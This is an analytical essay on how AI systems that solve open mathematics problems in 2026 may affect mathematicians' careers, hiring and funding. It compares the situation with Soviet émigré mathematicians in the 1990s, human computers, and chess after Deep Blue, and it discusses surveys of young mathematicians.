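Many mathematicians believe they are in the early, favorable part of this process. Abhishek Saha, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, spent a day using an OpenAI model on routine work that would have taken him weeks. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes him as feeling more like a "conductor" than "the whole orchestra." He expects colleagues who adapt to find "boundless possibilities." If the time spent on routine work was limiting his research, he can now attempt projects he would have had to skip.

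However, Saha also writes that the best models are at least as good, in his area, as "a solid and indefatigable PhD student." AI therefore complements the professor but could substitute for the student, because a professor who used to hand those weeks of work to a doctoral student now has less need of one. The expansion argument may hold for mathematicians with permanent posts but not for those seeking one, and Saha's day of work is evidence only about those who already have posts.

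Tao's version relies less on speed. He has long argued for mathematics at a larger scale, as Brox (2026) summarizes in *AI×Math*. Big collaborations have been rare partly because contributors with different backgrounds find it hard to check, and therefore trust, one another's work. Shared online platforms that track every change, combined with proof assistants such as Lean, would let a computer check each contribution. Amateurs could then take part, experts from distant fields could rely on one another's results, and AI could contribute on the same terms as a person. Previously impossible projects would become feasible, and someone would have to divide each problem into parts and decide what the results mean.

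This counts as reinstatement in the task model because coordinating hundreds of contributors is a new kind of work. Payment is again the weak point, since amateurs work for free. Mathematics could expand enormously under Tao's plan while the number of salaried mathematicians stayed flat.

Etingof and Gerovitch make the broadest case. Language models, they write, can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, and will soon uncover a great deal of interesting mathematics. Mathematicians would explore this new mathematics, decide which questions matter, explain what AI finds, and repair and formalize the existing literature. This last job is the most convincing example, because the errors and gaps were there before AI and took too much work to fix. Etingof and Gerovitch also expect more uses for mathematics outside universities, notably in AI safety. They show that there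 will be plenty of work worth doing, but concede that the profession's future depends on how society values and funds it.

AI results can create work for people. The Decoder reports that a week after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, human researchers adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture. On a smaller scale, AI helps Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, use unfamiliar fields. He says in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that this once meant reading a 500-page textbook that might turn out to be irrelevant, whereas AI now takes him to the parts he needs. He chooses a project's subject and methods, and has the model fill in details.

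Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in July, thinks mathematicians can keep supplying theories and ideas while AI handles technical details. As AI improves, he says, "we'll redefine what are technical details." Jordan Ellenberg similarly predicted in 2014 that mathematicians would reclassify whatever machines took over as "computation." Mathematicians did this with arithmetic and algebraic manipulation and kept their jobs, but each time there was harder work left for them to move on to. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, predicted in 2000 that computers would bring about a golden age by doing the boring parts of research, but that it was unlikely to last long.

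### More papers and more knowledge

If AI expands research capacity, the effect should be visible in what mathematicians produce, but so far most of the evidence is testimony. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told a panel reported by Physics World that AI was producing results in a day or two that would have taken a person months. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs between September 17 and October 8. One respondent reported large gains in the speed and strength of their results. Another said AI made writing code dozens or hundreds of times faster, but left them with code they couldn't review. Others said checking AI's answers took longer than working things out themselves would have.

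These accounts show that AI helps some mathematicians and not others. They can't be used to estimate an average gain, because the survey reached people through mailing lists and word of mouth, and nobody compared users with similar mathematicians who worked without AI. Submissions to arXiv have doubled in some areas, but the number of papers doesn't measure how much mathematicians gain from AI.

The number of papers is an especially poor measure of mathematical output now. In *This is normal bad work*, the mathematician Huiberts (2026) complained that OpenAI had split 372 results into 719 PDFs, so counting papers would almost double the apparent output. She also objected that the papers lacked proper attribution and contained errors serious enough to justify retraction. In her view, anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already known.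 Otherwise, readers have to work this out themselves.

One survey respondent described trying to do that work. They needed to understand an AI-generated paper before continuing a project, but couldn't make sense of its main theorem, and none of its human authors could clarify much. The project had been stuck for weeks. The same respondent had also avoided at least two projects for fear that a model would solve the problem first. Another respondent said partial results had become unpublishable, because somebody might quickly post a full solution. A proper measure of output would subtract these losses, which a count of papers leaves out.

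In early September, days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) worried about a larger loss. Engineers and forecasters already simulate fluids well, and a proof about blow-up would hardly change how they do it. He valued the problem as a source of further advances and feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could contaminate it. So far the outcome has been better. By Tao's account in November, the unforced Euler proof was readable, and the unforced Navier–Stokes paper had a clear strategy but still needed someone to write it up properly. People are digesting the proofs, but this took some of the field's best specialists, and the October release contained hundreds of results.

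The value people put on a new result also depends on what they think counts as progress. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts a checklist model, in which mathematics advances by settling famous problems, with a "generative encounter" model, in which progress is open-ended and depends on human purposes. A funder who holds the checklist model will see 2026 as a triumph that needed few mathematicians, whereas on the generative model much of the work has barely begun.

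Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that compelling explanations should get the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. Proofs served as a proxy for understanding, but AI can produce them without anyone understanding them. Hiring committees have mostly rewarded the work that took 60 hours in the example, which AI can now do. Unless they start rewarding the work that took the other 40, a young mathematician who spends time on explanation will look less productive than one who uses AI to write more papers.

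### What AI could not do in August, and what it has done since

Computer security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argued in August that mathematicians' remaining work was safe for the time being. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) describes AI models as nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. They wrote that AI's successes were either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques, and were "relatively low-hanging fruit." They granted that AI could choose a good direction and notice connections between distant fields, but they had not seen it identify the objects central to a question and build a substantial new theory around them.

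The essay's general comparison of AI with experienced mathematicians has not held up, at least for solving problems that have already been stated. The essay listed Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis among the summer's AI results, and three months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof. Most of the October results were not counterexamples, and neither Navier–Stokes nor the Riemann hypothesis was an easy problem.

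The claim about new theory has been more accurate. Tao (2026) described the September result on the Euler equations as a successful continuation of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof also used one of the approaches that experts had expected. Both are impressive uses of existing ideas, which Schneier and his co-author described as AI's strength.

The Riemann proof is harder to classify. On a very early look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a vast project connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to Torres's (2026) digest, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The proof may recombine existing theories on a huge scale, but it could also contain a new one, and number theorists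 are already discussing what its new ideas might lead to. Until people have read more of it, the proof can't count as evidence that AI does or doesn't build theories.

How much human direction a proof needs also matters for jobs. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work (another account says about six weeks), whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Expert guidance helped with the hardest problem, but hundreds of lesser results needed very little of it, and most mathematicians spend their careers on problems like these.

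Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal and joined OpenAI's safety team in July, doubts that theory-building will stay out of AI's reach. He told Understanding AI that people had said AI would never do mathematics, then that it would do contest problems but never research. Schneier and his co-author also expect AI to acquire this ability, probably sooner rather than later, so they treat the limit as temporary.

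Even if AI takes a long time to learn to build substantial new theories, the delay might protect few jobs, because most working mathematicians never build one. If theory-building were the only part of research left to people, universities might compete fiercely for a few dozen theorists and have no research reason to hire anyone else. Tasks such as teaching, checking and explaining protect most mathematicians better, if people still do them and someone pays for the work.

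### Tokens or a postdoc

One survey respondent reduced the question to a university administrator's choice between giving a professor 2,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which companies bill for AI, and funding a postdoc at 40,000 a year. The respondent had "no faith in admin to make the right decision" and pointed out that the companies claiming the two are equally good profit from selling the tokens. The respondent gave no currency, but the figures are probably in dollars, since most of those surveyed were in the United States.

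The 100-hour example shows what the administrator has to believe. Suppose the professor has 800 hours a year for research and the postdoc has 2,000. Suppose also that $2,000 covers the professor's computing for the year, which is true only at the lowest prices in Leech and colleagues' range.

| | Professor alone | Professor and postdoc | Added by the postdoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 8 results | 28 results | 20 results |
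| With AI doing the proving | 20 results | 70 results | 50 results |

The tokens are cheap, adding 12 results for $2,000, or about $170 each. But AI also makes the postdoc better value, cutting the salary cost per additional result from $2,000 to $800. Computing for the postdoc's 50 additional results would cost another $5,000 at the low price and $50,000 at the high one, so most of that saving disappears at the high price.

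If computing is cheap, buying tokens instead of hiring the postdoc makes sense in two situations. First, the administrator may believe that AI can also do the other 40 hours of work, so the postdoc would add no results. Events since August have made this more plausible, but people still do much of the checking and explaining. Second, the administrator may believe that 20 results are enough and the university has no use for another 50. This is the low-elasticity case again, and it is quite believable because universities don't have a quota of theorems.

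In both situations the administrator must also believe that the postdoc's other work is worth less than the $38,000 saved. Postdocs teach, run seminars and help doctoral students, and some become the next generation of professors. Other universities get most of that last benefit, because postdocs usually leave for a job elsewhere. A university can therefore benefit from buying the tokens even though mathematics loses a trained person. If every university makes the same calculation, there will be nobody to hire when the professor retires.

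In practice, administrators rarely judge research this closely. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* notes that universities largely defer to researchers' own communities about what their work is worth. A mathematics department asked to choose will probably want both, which would cost $42,000. Many young mathematicians already pay for tokens themselves. Among survey respondents with a subscription, 62 percent paid at least part of the cost themselves, and DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that about 17 percent of all respondents spend $200 a month on the top tier of ChatGPT. That is $2,400 a year, more than the administrator in the example would have given the professor.

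## What earlier shocks did to mathematicians' jobs

Mathematicians have faced sudden competition for jobs before. After the Soviet Union collapsed in the early 1990s, some of the world's best mathematicians came to America looking for work. A few decades earlier, electronic machines had replaced the people who did scientific arithmetic by hand. Chess players have lived with unbeatable software for about twenty years. How well people came through these changes depended partly on whether they were paid for results or for doing the work themselves.

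### Soviet mathematicians in American departments

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, a 2012 paper by the economists Borjas and Doran, measured how the arrival of Soviet mathematicians affected American mathematicians' careers. The two groups had worked apart for decades. In 1936, *Pravda* attacked the Moscow professor Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his best results for foreign journals, and his colleagues began publishing almost entirely in Russian. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialize in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics.

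After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its roughly 12,200 active mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. Between 1992 and 2008, those 336 published an average of 27 papers each, compared with about 7 for American mathematicians who had been active before 1990.

The differences between fields created a natural experiment. An American working on differential equations suddenly had strong new competitors and new ideas to draw on, while a statistician had few of either. Almost nobody had foreseen the collapse, so Americans had not chosen their fields with it in mind.

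The American Mathematical Society gave Borjas and Doran a database of every mathematician's papers by year and by field, with 63 fields in all. They added citation records and a genealogy that links doctoral students to their advisers. Their sample contained 29,392 Americans. They gave each person an overlap score, O, which is the correlation between how that person's papers and Soviet papers were spread across the fields. A score of 1 means that the two patterns match perfectly, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated. They then fitted the equation

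papers in a year = a + b + c + θ × T × O.

Here a is a constant for each person, b is a constant for each year, and c adjusts for years of experience. T is 0 before 1992 and 1 afterwards. The coefficient θ therefore measures how much more output changed after 1992 for someone with full overlap than for someone with none.

### What mathematicians in Soviet-style fields lost

| Outcome after 1992 | Full overlap compared with none |
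|---|---|
| Papers per year | 0.13 fewer, or 2.2 fewer over 17 years |
| Citations to each year's papers | about 20 fewer |
| Chance of moving to another institution | 17 percentage points higher |
| Rate of leaving publishing for good | about 50 percent higher |
| The same rate, for people with under ten years' experience | about three times as high |

The loss of 2.2 papers at full overlap is about a third of the 6.8 papers that the average American mathematician published in this period, and Borjas and Doran emphasize that figure. But hardly anyone had full overlap. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest score was Avner Friedman's 0.63, and the average doctoral adviser scored 0.09. At that score, the estimated loss is 0.2 papers in 17 years, or 3 percent. So the typical American lost little, and the damage fell on a minority. The quarter of mathematicians with the most overlap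 published 21 percent fewer papers between 1992 and 1999 than their earlier records predicted.

This group's expected number of papers in the most-cited tenth also fell by nearly a fifth. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this decline, but they didn't produce more highly cited papers than before. They may also have been unusual to begin with, since émigrés could choose their collaborators.

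Young mathematicians suffered most. For people with ten or more years of experience, the overlap score had no clear effect on whether they stopped publishing. When a department hired an émigré, its younger members became about 10 percentage points more likely to leave, but its older members did not. People who left such departments typically went to institutions that had published 91 percent fewer papers. Borjas and Doran did not adjust this figure for the standing of the department people left, so it probably exaggerates the harm. Elite departments hired many of the émigrés, and most moves from an elite department are downward whatever the reason.

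The effects also reached doctoral students. Students with an émigré adviser later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only 3 percent of students had such an adviser, and students with American advisers in Soviet-style fields published less than before. Borjas and Doran estimate that the net effect on students was negative.

### Why total output hardly grew

The émigrés' papers roughly filled a gap that had opened in Americans' output, instead of raising the total. Borjas and Doran used publication records from before 1992 to forecast what Americans would have published without the newcomers. The forecast for 1992 to 1999 was 9,482 papers a year. Americans published 8,875 a year and the émigrés 371, for a total of about 9,245.

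The evidence for a longer period is less clear. A second forecast put annual output for 1992 to 2008 at 7,548 papers, and the actual figure was 7,831. Americans fell short of the forecast by 149 papers a year, which is within the margin of error. The émigrés' own papers came to only about 6 percent of the forecast, so they could not have raised the total much. Borjas and Doran are right that the émigrés did not greatly enlarge American mathematics, but over the longer period most of their papers may have been additions to the total.

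Much of the displacement occurred because the number of posts was largely fixed. From 1990–91 to 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting mathematics departments grew only from 6,008 to 6,147, and it fell at the leading research departments. Because hiring was limited by vacancies, an émigré who got a post usually kept someone else from getting it. In 1991–92, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 percent of newly hired faculty, and 12 percent of new American PhDs were unemployed. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American departments, and all 54 refused. Funders could have paid for more first-rate mathematics and chose not to, which suggests that the elasticity of demand was low, at least in those years.

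Mathematicians also compete for journal pages and readers. If a journal publishes a fixed number of papers each year, a better submission pushes out a weaker one. More pages would not remove the limit entirely, because leading researchers can study only so many new results, and the rest may go unread.

### New ideas, larger teams and changes of field

The Soviet newcomers brought useful ideas. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Then he met Nicolai Reshetikhin, whose Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. After 1990, the share of American citations going to Soviet research roughly tripled.

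Using Soviet mathematicians' ideas often took more people. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, compared papers by mathematicians outside the Soviet Union in the 20 years before and after 1990. The average number of authors rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in fields where Soviet mathematicians were strong, and from 1.26 to 1.55 in fields where they were weak. The same pattern appeared in Japan, which received very few émigrés, so competition for local jobs probably did not cause it. Agrawal and colleagues think that as the subject grew, each person could master a smaller share of it and so needed collaborators.

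This shows that Western mathematicians learned from the new work, which qualifies the finding about lost output but doesn't reverse it. Borjas and Doran gave every author full credit for a joint paper, so larger teams should have raised individual paper counts in Soviet-style fields, but those counts fell.

Many American mathematicians responded by changing fields. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) followed Americans whose first paper was in one of the ten main Soviet fields. Before the Soviet collapse, 30 to 35 percent of their later papers were in other fields, and by 2005 the share was about half. New mathematicians also became less likely to start in Soviet-style fields, which accounted for 32 percent of first papers before 1992 and 25 percent afterwards. If the benefit of the new ideas had outweighed the harm from extra competition, people should have moved toward these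 fields. But people who changed fields took longer to finish their next paper. The most productive mathematicians were less likely to leave, and Borjas and Doran think this group probably gained most from the newcomers' ideas.

Events in the former Soviet Union support both parts of this account. In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran studied the mathematicians who stayed behind. When emigration from a field rose by 10 percentage points, those who remained in it published about 7 percent more. But people with the very best collaborators lost 8 percent of their output for every 10 percent of those collaborators who emigrated. Strong colleagues help the people who work with them directly, but for most others in the field they are mainly competitors. Borjas and Doran's 2014 review of their own findings, *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, calls the overall effect in America "mainly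 distributional."

### How far the émigrés resemble AI

AI has also brought a sudden supply of strong results, and mathematicians whose projects overlap with them face a similar problem. The young mathematician who dropped projects this autumn for fear that a model would finish first had the same reason to move as someone leaving differential equations in 1995. But a department that hired an émigré filled a vacancy, whereas a proof by AI leaves the vacancy open, and the university decides whether to fill it.

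Borjas and Doran's comparison of countries partly answers whether a flood of results does harm when nobody arrives to compete for jobs. It uses a different measure of overlap, also on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Country | Émigrés received | Change in papers per year for each 0.1 of overlap | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 336 | −0.15 | Yes |
| Israel | 122 | −0.08 | No |
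| India | 8 | −0.13 | Yes |
| Netherlands | 7 | −0.17 | Yes |
| Japan | 7 | +0.02 | No |
| China | 0 | +0.09 | No |

India and the Netherlands received hardly any émigrés, but their exposed mathematicians lost about as much as Americans did. The likely reason is competition for journal space and attention, and AI can compete for these too. Exposed mathematicians in Japan and China showed no such loss. Across the ten largest countries, Borjas and Doran found bigger losses where more émigrés arrived and where mathematicians relied more on international journals. Ten countries are too few to say precisely how much each kind of competition mattered.

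The émigrés also taught and supervised students, so a department that hired one instead of an American still had someone to do that work. If a university leaves a post empty because AI can prove theorems, it loses that teaching and supervision unless somebody else takes it on. The harm to mathematics could then be greater than in the 1990s, even if the number of theorems rises.

Changing fields also protects mathematicians less against AI. In 1995, a mathematician could move to a subject that few Soviet mathematicians had studied, but this year's AI results cover most of mathematics.

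Above all, the supply of émigrés was limited, whereas AI companies can keep producing results for as long as they pay for computing. Pronskikh (2026), in *Selling the Stock, Not the Cream*, argues that Soviet scientists commanded a premium in America because they brought a finite stock of unfamiliar knowledge, and that the premium had gone by the mid-2000s, once others had published and absorbed that knowledge. He relies heavily on individual careers, many of them in physics, so this is more a plausible explanation than a measured effect. The émigrés in America published about 371 papers a year in the 1990s, and in October OpenAI released full or partial solutions to about that many problems in one day.

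Universities in the 1990s paid mathematicians to do both research and teaching, and the émigrés did both. AI does much of the research but only some of the teaching, so the 1990s are a poor guide to how large its effect will be. They are more useful for predicting who will bear it, because young mathematicians without tenure will again be looking for work in a system with few openings.

### The people who were called computers

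Before electronic machines, a computer was a person who calculated for a living. These workers produced tables and test results by hand for observatories, engineers and government offices. Smithsonian Magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) describes computing in the early 1900s as an emerging career for women graduating from college, who otherwise mostly became teachers or nurses.

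There is no good national count of human computers, but some offices were large. The Mathematical Tables Project in New York, part of a Depression-era federal jobs program for the unemployed, had nearly 450 at its peak, according to Rankin's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*. The Christian Science Monitor reports that it still employed more than 300 in 1940, half of them using pencil and paper. The aeronautics laboratory at Langley, Virginia, now part of NASA, started its computing group with five women in 1935 and had trained about 400 by 1946, according to NASA.

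The job of human computer took years to disappear. IBM began selling its Model 701 electronic computer in 1952, and machines were doing nearly all such calculation by the 1960s. But Christine Darden joined Langley's computing pool as late as 1967, according to NASA. She fought to become an engineer and later became a leading expert on supersonic flight. Scientific American's *The Story of NASA's Real "Hidden Figures"* describes other women at Langley who became engineers or programmers. These are the careers people remember, so they are weak evidence of what happened to the typical human computer. Many had fewer options. A book review by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) notes that most workers in the large offices were high school graduates who needed a job.

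The number of mathematicians grew while this occupation was disappearing. This growth shows that machines could take over a huge amount of mathematical work without shrinking the profession. It isn't evidence that the machines created jobs for mathematicians, because Cold War spending and rising enrollment can explain it.

Part of the reason is that the two groups had different jobs. In the large offices, a few people with mathematical training divided each calculation into simple steps, and the human computers carried them out. Employers paid the computers for the numbers, so they had little reason to keep paying them once machines could produce the same numbers faster. The planners gained a better tool, and some computing staff helped create new work. The Tables Project, for example, became the basis for an institute for numerical analysis in Los Angeles, according to the University of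 Pennsylvania. AI differs from those machines because it can now do much of the planners' work too. A mathematician whose employer wants only correct theorems is therefore more like the human computers than the planners.

### Chess after Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about a decade programs on ordinary computers could beat anyone. Stronger machines do not seem to have made people lose interest in the game. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, though many of those accounts are idle. The pandemic, online streaming and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* all helped the game grow.

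Few people earn a living from chess. Roughly 2,000 people have earned the title of grandmaster, the highest in the game. The two players in the 2024 world championship match shared a prize fund of $2.5 million. Reliable figures on incomes are scarce, but informal estimates usually put the number of players who live comfortably on prize money alone in the dozens. Most other professionals coach, write, stream or combine chess with another job. By comparison, American mathematics and statistics departments alone had nearly 26,000 full-time faculty in 2018.

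Chess was also a precarious living before Deep Blue, so machines did not cause most of this difference, but they did take over some of the work. Players used to adjourn long games overnight and analyze the position with helpers. Organizers abandoned the practice in the 1990s, partly because players could consult a computer. Top players still pay human assistants to help them prepare, though engines now do most of the calculation.

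Spectators and sponsors pay to see people play chess. Programs play each other at a far higher standard, but their games attract much smaller audiences. Tournaments can therefore protect human players by banning engines, and they enforce the ban by searching players for hidden devices. An engineer who needs a theorem has no similar reason to insist that a person prove it without help.

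## Careers, hiring and funding in mathematics since AI began solving open problems

When Soviet mathematicians came to American departments in the 1990s, young people without tenure lost the most. This autumn Brandenberger and colleagues, three graduate students at MIT, asked doctoral students and postdocs how they see AI. The three students felt that Fields medalists had dominated the discussion and could speculate "from the safety of a secure job." Most respondents were pessimistic about their careers. There is much less evidence of what people and universities have done in response to AI, because universities mostly hire, admit students and set budgets once a year, and AI's first major result came only in May.

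### What early-career mathematicians expect

The project began in September as a survey of MIT's mathematics graduate students. The three reported those results in an open letter to their department. They then wrote a second survey for people at other universities, with more questions about how respondents used AI and about its ethics outside mathematics. Between September 17 and October 8, 268 people at nearly 60 institutions completed it. About 85 percent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Most were in the United States, and most worked in pure mathematics.

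Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether the probability of staying in academic mathematics after the PhD or postdoc had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months." They call it particularly striking that 69.9 percent of respondents said it had fallen. The other percentages in the table come from Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026).

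| Subject of the question | Pessimistic answer | Optimistic answer | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher | 266 |
| AI's effect on getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier | 262 |
| AI's effect on motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more | 263 |
| Using AI for research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it | 230 |

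According to Radar Digital, 81 percent of respondents had considered changing their career or academic plans because of AI. But only about 8 percent, or around 20 people, had already decided to change course, and a much larger group was undecided. Few liked the idea of AI solving a problem they had worked on. Romero reports that 86 people would be "very unhappy" and six would be "very happy."

Brandenberger and colleagues also asked how AI had affected people's growth as mathematicians, and the written answers were mixed. One respondent can now clear up a question about a paper without waiting to meet with an adviser. Another gets stuck less often, but has missed obvious observations because they weren't among the ideas AI suggested. A third sometimes asks AI to explain an argument instead of struggling with it, and finds the struggle harder each time: "I genuinely feel this is making me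 stupider." One doctoral student avoids AI for this reason and worries that classmates who use it have more publications.

DeepTech reports that nearly 70 percent of respondents also feared research money would move to private AI companies. Optimists and pessimists agreed most about the strain on people who review papers, unequal access to computing, and AI's consequences beyond mathematics. One respondent suggested that the effects on mathematicians' lives were trivial compared with the wider danger from AI.

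Established mathematicians often suggest that people could digest AI's proofs. Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether respondents would still want a career in mathematics if digestion became "the main creative task of human mathematicians." More than half said no, according to DeepTech. Some doubted that anyone would pay for digestion, including one who wrote that tenured people were leading this conversation and that large-scale funding was hard to imagine. Another respondent expected that a job reduced to digestion would be unpleasant.

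This rejection is a little surprising, because solving problems came third when respondents chose what they liked best about mathematics, behind understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty. One did not mind AI taking over the research frontier: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." The question also described an extreme case, a profession that does little besides digestion, whereas Tao wants mathematicians to give digestion more credit. People who would refuse a career of pure digestion might accept one that combines it with research.

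### How much the survey can tell us

Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating their survey as rigorous data collection. It spread through mailing lists and acquaintances, and people who were upset about AI probably had more reason to choose to answer. If pessimists were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a true share of 54 percent would have produced the survey's 70 percent. If they were three times as likely, the true share would be 44 percent. Pessimism is clearly common, but the survey isn't enough evidence that most young mathematicians share it.

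The figure of 69.9 percent also doesn't show how much each person's prospects changed. Someone whose own estimate of their chance of staying fell from 90 to 85 percent would count the same as someone who has given up. One respondent thought AI was now more likely to force them out of mathematics eventually, but added, "My plan is to ignore this and proceed with math for now."

The survey's timing could have biased the answers in either direction. It opened nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, when many people were still in shock, and some may have calmed down since. One respondent thought mathematicians were "grieving and adjusting" and would feel better with time. Others may have become gloomier, because almost all the answers arrived before OpenAI's release of October 6, and the survey closed six weeks before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

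Romero takes the answers as a sign that the field is dying, although he grants that feelings are changing weekly and that students may not do what they now expect. He argues that people who would have kept the academic tradition alive will leave. However, the survey measures how many people want academic jobs, while the number of jobs depends on how many posts universities fund. In the earlier illustration of faculty hiring, there were about 2,000 new PhDs a year and 600 vacancies. Even if 70 percent of those PhDs left mathematics, the remaining 600 would be enough to fill every post.

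The surplus of candidates for academic jobs is smaller than the number of graduates suggests, because many never wanted those jobs. Still, a moderate exodus would reduce the number of applicants before it reduced the number of faculty. It could do harm sooner than that, because people with the best offers elsewhere might leave first, and a department with fewer doctoral students would have fewer people to teach its calculus sections.

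### Hiring, applications and degrees

Job advertisements should be among the first things to change. American departments advertise most of their tenure-track posts in the autumn, so the advertisements for 2027 have been coming out since the summer's results. Most departments use MathJobs, a website run by the AMS, so somebody could compare the number of advertisements this season with last year's, but no such comparison has surfaced yet.

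In *Job market update, fall 2026*, Deal (2026) counted the professor-track linguistics jobs posted on Linguist List, a website for the field, between July 1 and November 15. The total was slightly higher than in 2025, but it was still the third-worst start to an academic year on record, after 2020 and 2025. Postings have been declining for ten years, mainly in North America and Britain. A severe fall in mathematics postings would therefore not be enough to show that AI was responsible, because linguistics, another small academic field, has had a severe fall that began long before AI could do research.

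Some departments were still hiring at the end of the summer. Of nine consecutive advertisements posted over ten days on the European Mathematical Society's *Jobs* page, seven were for postdocs or similar jobs, one was for a doctoral student and one was for a lecturer. The universities had probably secured the money for these jobs before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and ten days is too short a period to show a trend.

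Most other evidence will take longer to arrive.

| What people do | What is known so far | When AI's effect could first appear |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for doctoral programs | Most deadlines for autumn 2027 fall in December and January | Early 2027 |
| Start a doctorate | This autumn's new students applied before AI's first major result | Autumn 2027 |
| Complete a mathematics major | Most students choosing a major now will graduate in 2028 or later | 2028, though course enrollment may change sooner |
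| Find a job after the PhD | The latest NCSES figures are for 2024 | Probably 2028 |

Doctoral applications will be especially informative, because the survey reached only people who had already committed several years to mathematics. Mathematicians seem to expect applicants to have doubts. The essay by Etingof and Gerovitch appeared in October in a week of blog posts for people considering a PhD, doing one or looking for a postdoc. One survey respondent couldn't think of a good reason for a high school student to pursue a mathematics degree, except perhaps that no other degree seemed safer from AI.

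### Budget cuts, visas and fewer students

Even when these figures arrive, AI will be only one possible explanation for them. American research funding was disrupted before AI solved any famous problem. According to *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026), the US government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in grants from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation (NSF) in early 2025, affecting about 3,800 projects. The government also proposed cutting the NSF, the main federal funder of pure mathematics, by 55 percent for 2026.

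Sabine Chu of MIT's student newspaper reports that federal cuts since the start of 2025 have led universities, including MIT, to shrink many of their graduate programs. If mathematics departments admit fewer doctoral students in 2027, they may be following plans made before AI disproved the unit distance conjecture.

Azoulay and colleagues surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical science soon after the policy changes began. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from how they felt six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points, and satisfaction with doing a PhD fell by 16. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (Powell, 2026) links the change in mood to policy on international students as well as funding. Many doctoral students in American mathematics come from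 abroad, so visa rules could reduce their numbers too.

Political decisions can therefore demoralize young scientists even when AI is not involved. The two surveys don't show which shock was worse, because Azoulay and colleagues measured how many people expected to stay, while Brandenberger and colleagues counted everyone whose chances had fallen, even slightly.

The question that produced the 69.9 percent figure doesn't mention AI either, so a student who feared losing a visa or a grant could also have answered that their chances had fallen. But AI was probably the main cause, because the question was about the previous couple of months and the funding cuts had begun more than a year before that. When Brandenberger and colleagues asked specifically about AI's effect on getting a tenure-track job, the answers were even more pessimistic.

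Demography will also affect the figures. Forecasters expected the number of Americans finishing high school to peak around 2025 and then decline for years, because births fell after the 2008 financial crisis. With fewer undergraduates, departments need fewer doctoral students to teach calculus.

The most practical way to separate these causes is to compare mathematics with similar subjects. Suppose advertisements for mathematics posts fell by 20 percent and those for physics and chemistry posts fell by 12 percent. The difference of 8 percentage points would be a first estimate of the decline specific to mathematics. This estimate might include the effects of causes other than AI, such as a cut to a grant program that only mathematicians use. It would also miss part of AI's effect if AI were reducing jobs in physics and chemistry too.

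No comparison can fully separate the effects of AI from those of budget cuts, because politicians can use AI to justify the cuts. If the government cuts mathematics grants because it believes AI can do the work, mathematicians will lose jobs because of AI even if that belief is wrong. Understanding AI describes a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. Two people interviewed for the article, Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame, saw the report as an example of rhetoric that could lead to funding cuts. One survey respondent similarly worried about universities using AI "as a justification for hiring less tenure-track faculty."

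### Mathematicians who have joined AI companies

The most visible career moves this year have been to AI companies. Jacob Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI on July 23, just after receiving the Fields Medal, and told Understanding AI that he was using the publicity to direct people into AI safety. He is confident that AI will very soon be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do." His move shows that a leading mathematician considers other work more urgent, but it isn't evidence that academic jobs are disappearing, since a new Fields medalist can easily find one.

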